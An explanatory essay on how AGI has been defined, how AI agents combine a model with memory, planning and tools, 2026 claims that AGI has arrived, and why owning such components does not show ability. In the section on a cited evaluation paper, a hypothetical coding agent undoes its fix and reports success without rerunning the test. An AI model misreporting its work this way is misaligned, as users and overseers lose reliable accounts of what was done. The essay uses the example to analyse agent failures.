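# Defining AGI by memory, planning and tool use: why the definition fails and what stricter thresholds could require

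## What AGI has meant and what an AI agent is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at roughly the human level. People usually contrast it with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess, but they disagree about exactly what AGI requires. The disagreement matters more now that companies run language models (systems like the one behind ChatGPT, which take in and produce text) as *agents*. An agent carries out multi-step jobs, with extra software that lets it store notes, make plans and act on other programs. Some people hold that a model with these additions already meets the definition of AGI, while others object that almost every agent has them.

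### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that new technology might set off. He wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do a person's job in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

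Few AI researchers seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper. The term spread through Ben Goertzel, who around 2002 was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said he thought the phrase lacked pizazz but was the best option available. He and Pennachin rejected "strong AI", a term the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using, because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI" and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years later.

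In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to researchers who felt, after the chess machine Deep Blue, that the field had narrowed to winning single games and lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work later helped the whole field.

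The meaning of AGI has also changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept failing at tasks like opening doors and doing laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. The definitions were narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

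In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as reported in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The company's mission is to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps that mission but does not repeat the definition, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the new text as a sign that the company now puts less weight on AGI.

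### Four families of definitions

Most current definitions of AGI fall into four groups, based on the breadth of a system's tasks, its ability to learn, a list of mental faculties, or its economic output.

The most familiar definition of AGI is based on breadth. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, asks for an AI at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". Benjamin Todd, who quotes Hinton in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that this definition doesn't specify which humans to compare with. A language model can already beat a randomly chosen person at olympiad mathematics, but that is a weak comparison for paid work, because employers choose people for their skills. Google DeepMind's researchers addressed this by grading systems in levels against skilled adults. The list of cognitive tasks also has no natural end.

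A second way to define AGI is by what a system can learn, rather than what it can do today. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), an independent monograph, Boris Kriuk gives the general form of this definition as a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can, given a reasonable amount of experience. The best-known related account is François Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Kriuk thinks the difficulty is in the word "learning". It might cover learning from a few examples in a prompt, or from further training, or only from complete retraining, and very broad training beforehand can look like learning when it is not.

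Some definitions of AGI break intelligence into faculties and check each one. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors published "A definition of AGI", which lists ten cognitive capabilities and sets the human level at 100%. Todd reports that GPT-5 scored 57%, with results close to human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but far below it on speed, memory, vision and hearing. He expects a newer model inside an agent to do better, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every capability.

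OpenAI's charter gives the standard example of an economic definition of AGI. Todd reads it as a demanding test that an AI passes only if employers would prefer it to a human for almost any job.

Sorting the definitions into these families is a convenience. Gubrud's 1997 definition partly fits three of them, since his systems acquire knowledge, reason with it and take over people's work. Kriuk has no economic family and instead groups together definitions based on a single underlying mechanism. That group could include AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that pursues goals across a wide range of environments. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* notes that no computer can run AIXI, and that no regulator or academic body has the authority to settle what AGI means.

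The terms "memory" and "planning" can be confusing because they appear on lists of faculties and also name parts of an AI agent. In the 2025 paper, memory is an ability that a system is scored on, whereas in an agent it is a file or a database.

### One job, step by step

"Agent" has no agreed definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that computer scientists have used the word in incompatible ways since the 1970s, and the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison complains that some people call any model with tools attached an "agent". The narrower sense is the useful one here. An agent is a language model that runs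 in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing.

The model needs help to do this, because by itself it can only turn text into more text. It cannot open a web page or save a file. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the *harness*, does those things. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in coding agents such as Codex, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects the output, manages permissions and determines when to stop. The model and harness are separable; InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness can work with any model behind a compatible interface.

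Suppose, with invented prices, that someone asks an agent to plan three nights in Lisbon for two people, for at most €900.

1. The harness puts together a text. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the request itself, and anything useful from earlier sessions, such as a note that this traveller refuses to fly before eight in the morning. It sends all of this to the model.
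2. The model writes a plan: find flights, find a hotel, add up the cost, keep something back for food.
3. The model then writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text with the name of the flight-search tool and the details to search for (cities, dates, two passengers). At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The harness spots the call, runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text.
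4. The model runs again on the longer text. The cheapest flights at a civilised hour cost €430, so it writes a note, "flights 430, 470 left", and the harness saves it.
5. A hotel search comes back with €510 for three nights, which is too much. The model changes its plan and asks for hotels further from the centre. This time there is a room for €330, which leaves €140 for food.
6. The model writes an ordinary answer with no tool call in it. The harness treats that as the end of the job and shows the itinerary to the traveller.

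The loop matters most at step 5, because a model that wrote the whole itinerary in one go would have had to guess the hotel price. Anthropic advises developers, in a passage Willison quotes, that an agent should get "ground truth" from its environment at every step, meaning real results from tools or from running code, so that it can judge its progress. Developers usually also add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, in case the agent never finishes.

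### What the parts are

The description of an agent as a model plus three components comes largely from a June 2023 blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng. Experimental programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI were attracting attention, and she described the common design of such systems as a language model "brain" with planning, memory and tool use around it. She was explaining how people build agents, not defining AGI. Variations of her list are still in use. Anthropic, for example, later named a model with retrieval, tools and memory as its basic building block, which leaves planning to the model itself.

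**The context window.** A model can take account of only a limited amount of text at once, including what it writes as well as what it receives. Engineers measure this limit in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the Lisbon job, the text grew with every search. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the whole window, so something has to manage the space. A common remedy is *compaction*, in which the system replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Weng treats the window as the agent's short-term memory. Running the model does not change its weights, the numbers set in training, so the model retains nothing of the Lisbon text once it leaves the window.

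**The memory layer.** Anything that must last longer has to be stored outside the model. The simplest version is a text file that the agent adds lines to and the harness later pastes back in. For large collections, developers often use a *vector store*. A separate model converts each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent needs something, the software converts the query into a vector q in the same way, computes the inner product q · v with each note's vector v (multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results), and returns the few notes with the highest values. A search for "departure times" can therefore find "hates getting up early", though the two share no words.

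Comparing the query with every note takes too long when there are millions of them, so practical systems use approximate methods. These are much faster but slightly less accurate, as Weng explains, and they can miss a note that is in the store. One such method, HNSW, links the vectors into a layered network and moves from point to point towards the query, with long jumps in the upper layers and short ones at the bottom.

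The **planner** is the hardest part to identify because it often isn't a separate piece of software. The developer asks the model for the steps, and the plan is a list in the context window, as in the Lisbon example. A more elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, has the model propose several next steps at each stage, scores them, and searches the resulting tree for a good route. In another, LLM+P, the model translates the problem into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the solution back into English. LLM+P needs a formal description of the domain, which Weng says is common in some robotics settings and rare elsewhere.

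She also counts revision as part of planning. In the ReAct method, the model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation of the result. This did better than the same set-up without the thoughts, both on questions that required looking up facts and on decision-making tasks. In Reflexion, the model also writes down what went wrong after a failure, and up to three of these reflections go into its context for the next attempt.

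**Tools.** A tool is a function in another program, supplied to the model with a description of what it does and what input it takes. It may be a search engine, a calculator, a booking system or another AI model. Lassiter and Bent stress that information can travel both ways, so a tool may fetch a price or make a reservation. A model that has access to a tool may still use it badly. API-Bank, a 2023 test with 53 tools, separates three levels of skill: calling a tool correctly from its description, finding the right tool by searching and reading the documentation, and planning a series of calls to meet a vague request, such as booking a trip.

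In an early experiment, researchers working on a design called MRKL trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, to use a calculator for arithmetic. It had more trouble with word problems than with sums written out explicitly, because it did not reliably pick out the right numbers to pass to the calculator. Weng concluded that even when a tool works reliably, the result depends on the model's ability to use it at the right time and in the right way.

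## Who says AGI has arrived, and by what definition

Weng listed the parts of an agent to explain how people build one. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital went much further, claiming that agents able to work for long stretches are already AGI. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI made similar announcements later in the year, and four academics argued in *Nature* that even a plain language model qualifies. Those who say AGI has arrived do not share a definition, and some gave none.

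### Sequoia's definition and a builder's version

Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The firm admits that investors have no standing to propose a technical definition, so it offers a functional one that depends much more on whether the AI gets the job done than on how.

According to Sequoia, a person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it, and can work towards an answer by trying things and correcting course. The firm says that an AI gets the knowledge from pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of text), the reasoning from extra computation before it answers, and the iteration from long-running agents. It dates the knowledge to ChatGPT in 2022, the reasoning to OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and the iteration to coding agents such as Claude Code in the weeks before the essay.

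The essay's main example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn but finds that job titles reveal little about who is good. It then searches YouTube for conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, and looks for those who have recently posted less, since that may mean they are losing interest in their job. After 31 minutes, it has one candidate and a draft email. The essay names neither the founder nor the agent, so the story illustrates the definition without testing it.

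Sequoia is best read as defining AGI by what a system can achieve. The ingredients explain how current systems got there, and someone could accept the definition while doubting that the ingredients are enough. Sequoia concedes that agents still invent facts, lose context and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach, and it puts their reliable working time at about 30 minutes. The definition has no pass mark for deciding whether that is good enough. Sequoia suggests an informal test, whether you can "hire" the agent, and lists commercial products that it says function as a lawyer, a recruiter or a security tester, but it gives no results for any of them.

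One definition, written for people who build business software, describes AGI as a self-improving, opinionated system with persistent memory that can act and optimize towards a goal. In practice, the test is whether the software can take a vague instruction, make a plan, carry it out, remember the result and do better next time. Engineers may like this definition because they can use it as a specification. Someone could measure whether the system improves, but a developer can install memory and the ability to act, and having them does not show that the system uses them well.

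### Huang and Brockman

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has said more than once that AGI is here. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman so earlier in 2026, and that he counted as AGI an AI agent whose app catches on briefly, reaches a value of a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His definition is far below the standard in OpenAI's charter, because an AI could meet it with a single commercial hit and still be unable to run a lasting business.

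On an Nvidia earnings call, he worded it differently again, saying that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point" (quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*). The qualifier makes the claim much weaker, since even a narrow chess program beats every human at its one task.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported the claim with no such qualifier. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 to come, so Huang was also praising a customer's product.

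Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been more cautious in the spring. He told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI to be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others, but still able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer.

At Astra's launch he said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. He ended the press briefing with the line Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the same briefing he acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself isn't officially calling Astra AGI.

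Brockman gave a longer explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said people at OpenAI had originally imagined a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

The interviewer thought AGI was somehow connected to learning. He said agents had become far more useful once they could remember things by writing them down, and asked whether that was enough or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. In his view, the system has to learn from you and adapt to your needs, but its memory could be in the model's weights or in a scratchpad of notes. This standard is functional, like Sequoia's, but stricter in one way, because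 an agent could meet Sequoia's by finding a good job candidate in half an hour even if it remembered nothing about it the next day. Brockman didn't say how anyone would check whether a system meets his standard.

The AGI Society is an association linked to a conference and a journal on AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, test or threshold for the September claims. It then compares Astra against tests that researchers have proposed.

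### The argument in *Nature*

A more careful argument appeared in February 2026, before Astra existed. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Johnson describes their reasoning in an account for the university.

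1. General intelligence means breadth, which is ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with depth, which is strong performance within those domains.
2. It does not require perfect knowledge or mastery of every task, because no human has either. Nor does it require a human-like mind, or abilities beyond the human level.
3. We should assess a machine as we assess people, by looking at increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Above it come gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans ever manage.
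4. The best language models have reached the first two tiers. In a test by another San Diego group in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.
5. We credit people with general intelligence on this kind of evidence, so we should credit the models too.

Chen and colleagues also answer the usual objections. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, since people have false memories and biases. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They regard demands for perfect reliability, instant learning or profit as industry standards that no individual person has to meet, and they hold that autonomy contributes nothing to intelligence. On this view, a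 bare language model with no memory layer, planner or tools can be AGI, while OpenAI's charter requires a "highly autonomous" system.

Step 5 is the weak point. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we can assume she can also do things like remember last week and notice when a question has changed, because these abilities usually come together in people. If they don't come together in a machine, which is possible, a medal is much weaker evidence of general ability.

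In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay expanding on their short reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They give the example of pigeons that psychologists trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort pictures they had never seen, but that did not show abstract or flexible reasoning. They also describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

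They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because companies can train on the test questions or close imitations of them. Their best evidence comes from medicine, where models still answered correctly after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unstable when researchers made small changes to the test. This matters for Chen's second tier because it suggests that a high score can come from something other than the skill the test is meant to measure.

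Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that later economic definitions diluted it. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already required systems that could do a person's job in industrial or military operations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast from before the agents that impressed Sequoia. Slow economic effects could also reflect slow adoption.

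The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the *Nature* piece slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone might grant that a model has some general intelligence and still deny that it is what people have been predicting, fearing and investing in under the name AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a related distinction between how general a system is and how capable it is. He says pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig therefore announced the arrival of AGI in 2023. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also reports the views of two researchers from the field's early days. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it is faster than he is but does nothing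 he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### When the word stops being useful

A company choosing software can't currently use the term AGI to separate strong systems from weak ones, because the language models of 2023 qualify by Agüera y Arcas's standard and Astra fails by Goertzel's. A definition that requires only memory, planning and action would include almost every agent on the market.

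Forecasters also need "AGI" to have a clear meaning. Suppose two people bet in 2020 on whether AGI would exist by the end of 2026. Both could now claim to have won, one citing Chen and colleagues and the other Quattrociocchi and colleagues, and no further fact about the models would settle the dispute. A contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives has the same problem, with more money or power at stake.

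Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In her view, the vagueness did little harm while AI was far from all of them, and the word usefully marked a contrast with narrow programs such as spam filters. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner attributes much of this to jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

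She imagines three people discussing AGI who believe they mean the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while others say it is still a decade or more away.

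Some of this confusion may come from getting closer to AGI. A vague term is enough when the goal is distant, just as a traveller on another continent can say she is going to Paris but needs a street once she reaches the city. On this view, the quarrels over definitions don't show that the idea was always empty, and they might even be weak evidence that AI has come close. Toner's picture of the cloud is compatible with that, since she thinks the term worked well from a distance. But explaining the confusion does not remove it, and the people with the bet still need a more precise definition.

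Toner suggested that "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, is still a useful term because such AI remains far off. A reader commenting on her essay doubted that the term would stay useful, since misleading definitions of it were already appearing. That doubt looked reasonable by November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he didn't name the model he meant or offer specific evidence in the post.

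The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that there are still no level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both men can have their facts right, because Musk was reasoning from one extraordinary result and LeCun from an ordinary skill that machines lack.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said only that superintelligence was approaching. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his view that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence, though mathematicians were still checking the Riemann proof at the time. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he also expects AI to automate AI research soon, because he considers it much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.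 That inference is unsafe because AI abilities are jagged, so a system that solves a harder problem may still fail at an easier one. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but he made no claim about AGI in the remarks reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (Business Standard, 2026).

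### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a definition of AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their partnership came to include an "AGI clause" that could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

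The companies rewrote their agreement twice within six months. OpenAI (2025) published the October terms and OpenAI (2026) the April ones.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Clause removed |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
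| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is winding down transfers beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI, for access by outside developers | Ended, though products still launch there first |

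The October version had already weakened the clause, since Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products even after AGI. The main terms that still depended on the panel were the revenue share, the research methods and the exclusivity. Microsoft receives 20% of what OpenAI earns from selling its products, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Yet the published terms included no test for the panel to apply, so its members would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" covers and which humans to compare AI with.

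In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their deal with dates and a cap. OpenAI's announcement of the new terms does not mention AGI and states that the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," and added that Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

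Nothing since then suggests that it has come back. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described another revision, but the change it describes, Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, was already part of the April terms. Brockman's statement in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI therefore had no known effect on the contract. Under the October terms, the panel would have reviewed a formal declaration, and its decision could have affected the revenue share.

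The episode shows that two well-advised companies, with a great deal of money at stake, preferred fixed dates to a definition of AGI. It doesn't quite show that no definition can support a contract, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. The Decoder, citing The Information, says the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud.

### Keep the word, replace it or tighten it

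Leaving "AGI" vague has some appeal. Even Toner allows that vagueness suits a term like "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who expects AI to become very good very soon and to matter enormously. Brockman's "AGI era" is similarly vague. An era has no exact starting date, so he can use the phrase without naming the model that reached AGI, but this also means nobody can show the claim to be wrong.

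Toner would mostly replace the word. When people say that everything will change "once we have AGI", she wants them to name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it would change things. She offers four candidates:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off very rapid further progress;
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips;
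- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Different evidence would be relevant to each of these, and one could arrive years before another. She recommends that people who expect a radical transformation make vivid predictions, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

Huang would instead ask whether AI is doing "productive and useful work" and "generating profitable tokens", since companies charge for a model's output by the token. TechRadar objects that scams are profitable too. In Tech Policy Press, a critic of the *Nature* comment prefers clear descriptions of what machines do to talk of humanlike thinking.

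Narrower terms still need a threshold. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, what they are adapting to, or how quickly. Somebody has to choose a test and a score, and could use them to define AGI just as well. The word already appears in company missions, forecasts and public debate, and is unlikely to vanish because a few writers drop it. These are reasons to tighten the definition, but nobody has the authority to impose a stricter one, and a company whose product fails the new test can keep using the old definition.

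At a minimum, a stricter definition would have to exclude some systems that the looser ones accept. The obvious ones to start with are agents that qualify because of their components.

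## Why having memory, a planner and tools does not show ability

Under a *component definition*, a system is AGI if it has certain parts, such as a memory layer, a planner and tools, regardless of what it achieves with them. The software builders' definition in the previous section comes close to this, since a developer can install most of what it requires. But nearly every AI agent now has these parts, and some agents are far more capable than others.

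The argument against component definitions goes like this:

1. A component definition asks whether a system has memory, a planner and tools.
2. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the experimental programs of 2023, fit that description. They were the kind of system Weng had in mind when she listed the parts.
3. A coding agent of 2026 fits it too.
4. The 2026 agent can do far more, largely because the model inside it is much better.
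5. The definition therefore puts both in the same category, and knowing that a system meets it reveals very little about what the system can do.

A reasonable objection to step 2 is that the 2023 components were too crude to count. The definition then needs a standard for how good a memory or a planner has to be. The obvious way to set that standard is to test what the agent can do with the component, which would make the definition depend on ability rather than on having the components.

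### How much the parts change the odds

A little probability shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every general system has memory, a planner and tools, and that 95% of the systems that aren't general have them as well. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the parts turn up in the two groups:

P(parts | general) / P(parts | not general) = 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Finding that a system has memory, a planner and tools multiplies the odds that it is general by this number. If someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9), this raises it to about 10.5%. By comparison, a test that 90% of general systems pass and only 10% of the others do has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a pass would raise the same 10% to 50%.

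The ratio depends on how common the parts are among ordinary systems. If only 5% of ordinary systems had memory, a planner and tools, the ratio would be 20, and finding the parts would raise the chance from 10% to about 69%. So a list of parts was better evidence when few systems had them, and it becomes weaker evidence as more developers copy the design.

These numbers rest on the doubtful assumption that every general system has a memory layer, so that a system without one can't be general. Imagine a system that learns from each job by adjusting its own weights. It remembers that the Lisbon traveller hates early flights, although it never saved a note about it. A component definition rejects this system because it has no memory layer, even if it remembers better than any agent with a vector store. Component definitions can therefore also make the opposite mistake, excluding a capable system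 because of how its developers built it.

A natural way to fix the definition is to let "memory" mean the ability to remember, wherever the information is kept. Brockman took this view when he said that an AGI's memory could be in its weights or in a scratchpad. But checking for that ability requires seeing whether the system remembers, because a list of its parts doesn't show this.

If "AGI" just means a model with memory, a planner and tools, then an agent that has them is AGI by definition, and nobody can refute that. A defender might therefore say that evidence of ability is irrelevant. But people who ask whether AGI has arrived usually want to know something further, such as whether it could do their job or whether it is dangerous. Under this definition the answer would be yes, and they would still know almost nothing about either.

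### A part and its use

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) distinguishes between a component, such as a memory store, and how an agent uses it. An agent may have a good memory store but never reconcile new information with what is already there. It may have dozens of tools but ignore the result of one when it calls the next.

The three researchers, who work at the University of Edinburgh, want to score an agent's whole run on a task instead of only the final result. They write the run as a sequence

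τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

in which each *a* is an action, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and each *o* is what the agent gets back. They then propose five criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. Four of them correspond to components that agents usually have: memory, tools, planning and *control flow*, the logic that determines what happens next and when to stop. The fifth is about whether the agent keeps track of how its own work is going, and Upreti and colleagues think most current designs have no component for that.

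To test a criterion, an evaluator runs a task, changes one thing about it (a *perturbation*) and runs it again. If the agent behaves differently the second time, the change is the likely reason.

| Criterion | Component | What the evaluator changes | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow | Relevant and irrelevant details of the request | Responds differently only when a relevant detail changes |
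| Temporal continuity | Memory | Adds facts that conflict with later ones, leaves a longer gap before a fact is needed, or runs past the context window | Recalls earlier facts, updates them and notices contradictions |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Takes away tools or kinds of input, such as images | Does better with everything than with the best single one |
| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Puts different kinds of error into tool results | Responds to the kind of error and revises its plan |
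| Metacognitive monitoring | Usually none | Varies the difficulty, includes impossible tasks and asks the agent to predict its own results | Matches effort to difficulty and recognizes when it is failing |

Upreti and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an imaginary coding agent asked to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the files and correctly guesses that a line contains "<" where it should have "<=". It makes the change and reruns the test, which now fails for a different reason. The agent edits the file a second time, accidentally restores the original "<" and, without rerunning the test, announces that it has fixed the problem.

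This agent has tools and uses them, and it would meet a definition of AGI based on components. Each step might look sensible in isolation, but the agent loses track of its earlier edit, which is a memory failure. It also mistakes a new error for the old one, which is a planning failure, and stops without checking, which is a control-flow failure.

The paper proposes measurements but reports no benchmark results, and the scores it suggests for typical agents are illustrative guesses. It makes no claim about general intelligence. Upreti and colleagues predict that two agents with the same overall score can have quite different profiles, and that these differences will predict how the agents fail in real use, but they leave testing this to future work. They also haven't set pass marks, and the criteria overlap, since a single mistake can lower several scores.

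The paper draws a useful distinction, but it can't show how well any real agent uses its parts. The best available evidence comes from benchmarks that other groups designed for other purposes. These mostly score the final result, so they measure planning and tool use less directly than the proposed perturbations would.

### Planning: repeating a step or changing course

Suppose the hotel search in the Lisbon job goes wrong. It could do so in several ways:

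- The search tool rejects the dates because they are in the wrong format. The agent should correct them and try again.
- The tool doesn't cover Portugal. No amount of reformatting will help, so the agent should find another tool.
- The tool works, but returns hotels in Lisbon, Ohio. There is no error message, and the agent has to notice the problem by itself.

A poor agent might send the same request again in all three cases. It has a plan in the sense that its context contains a list with "find a hotel" on it, but it doesn't use what it learns to revise the plan. A better agent works out the type of failure and changes its approach. Repeating a request is sometimes right, because one that failed when a server was briefly overloaded may well succeed the second time. Upreti and colleagues would therefore insert several types of error and check whether the agent's response varies with the type.

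The closest large-scale evidence comes from *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning test that gives language models 18 tools for finding transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions in 40 cities. Another model plays a customer who adds and revises requirements during the conversation. The hardest conversations have up to 15 customer turns and can take more than 150 tool calls.

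Shen and colleagues score each trip plan by two standards. Under the strict standard, the plan must be feasible, satisfy eight general rules for a sensible itinerary and meet all the customer's requirements. The loose standard also requires a feasible plan but allows up to two breaches of the general rules and one missed requirement.

The best model was GPT-5.2 with "thinking" switched on, which means that it writes out its reasoning before it acts. On the easy trips it passed 49% by the strict rule and 66% by the loose one. Over the whole benchmark it managed 18.5% and 45%. (The paper's text at one point gives 18.5% as the best strict score on the easy trips, but its results table shows that this is the overall figure.)

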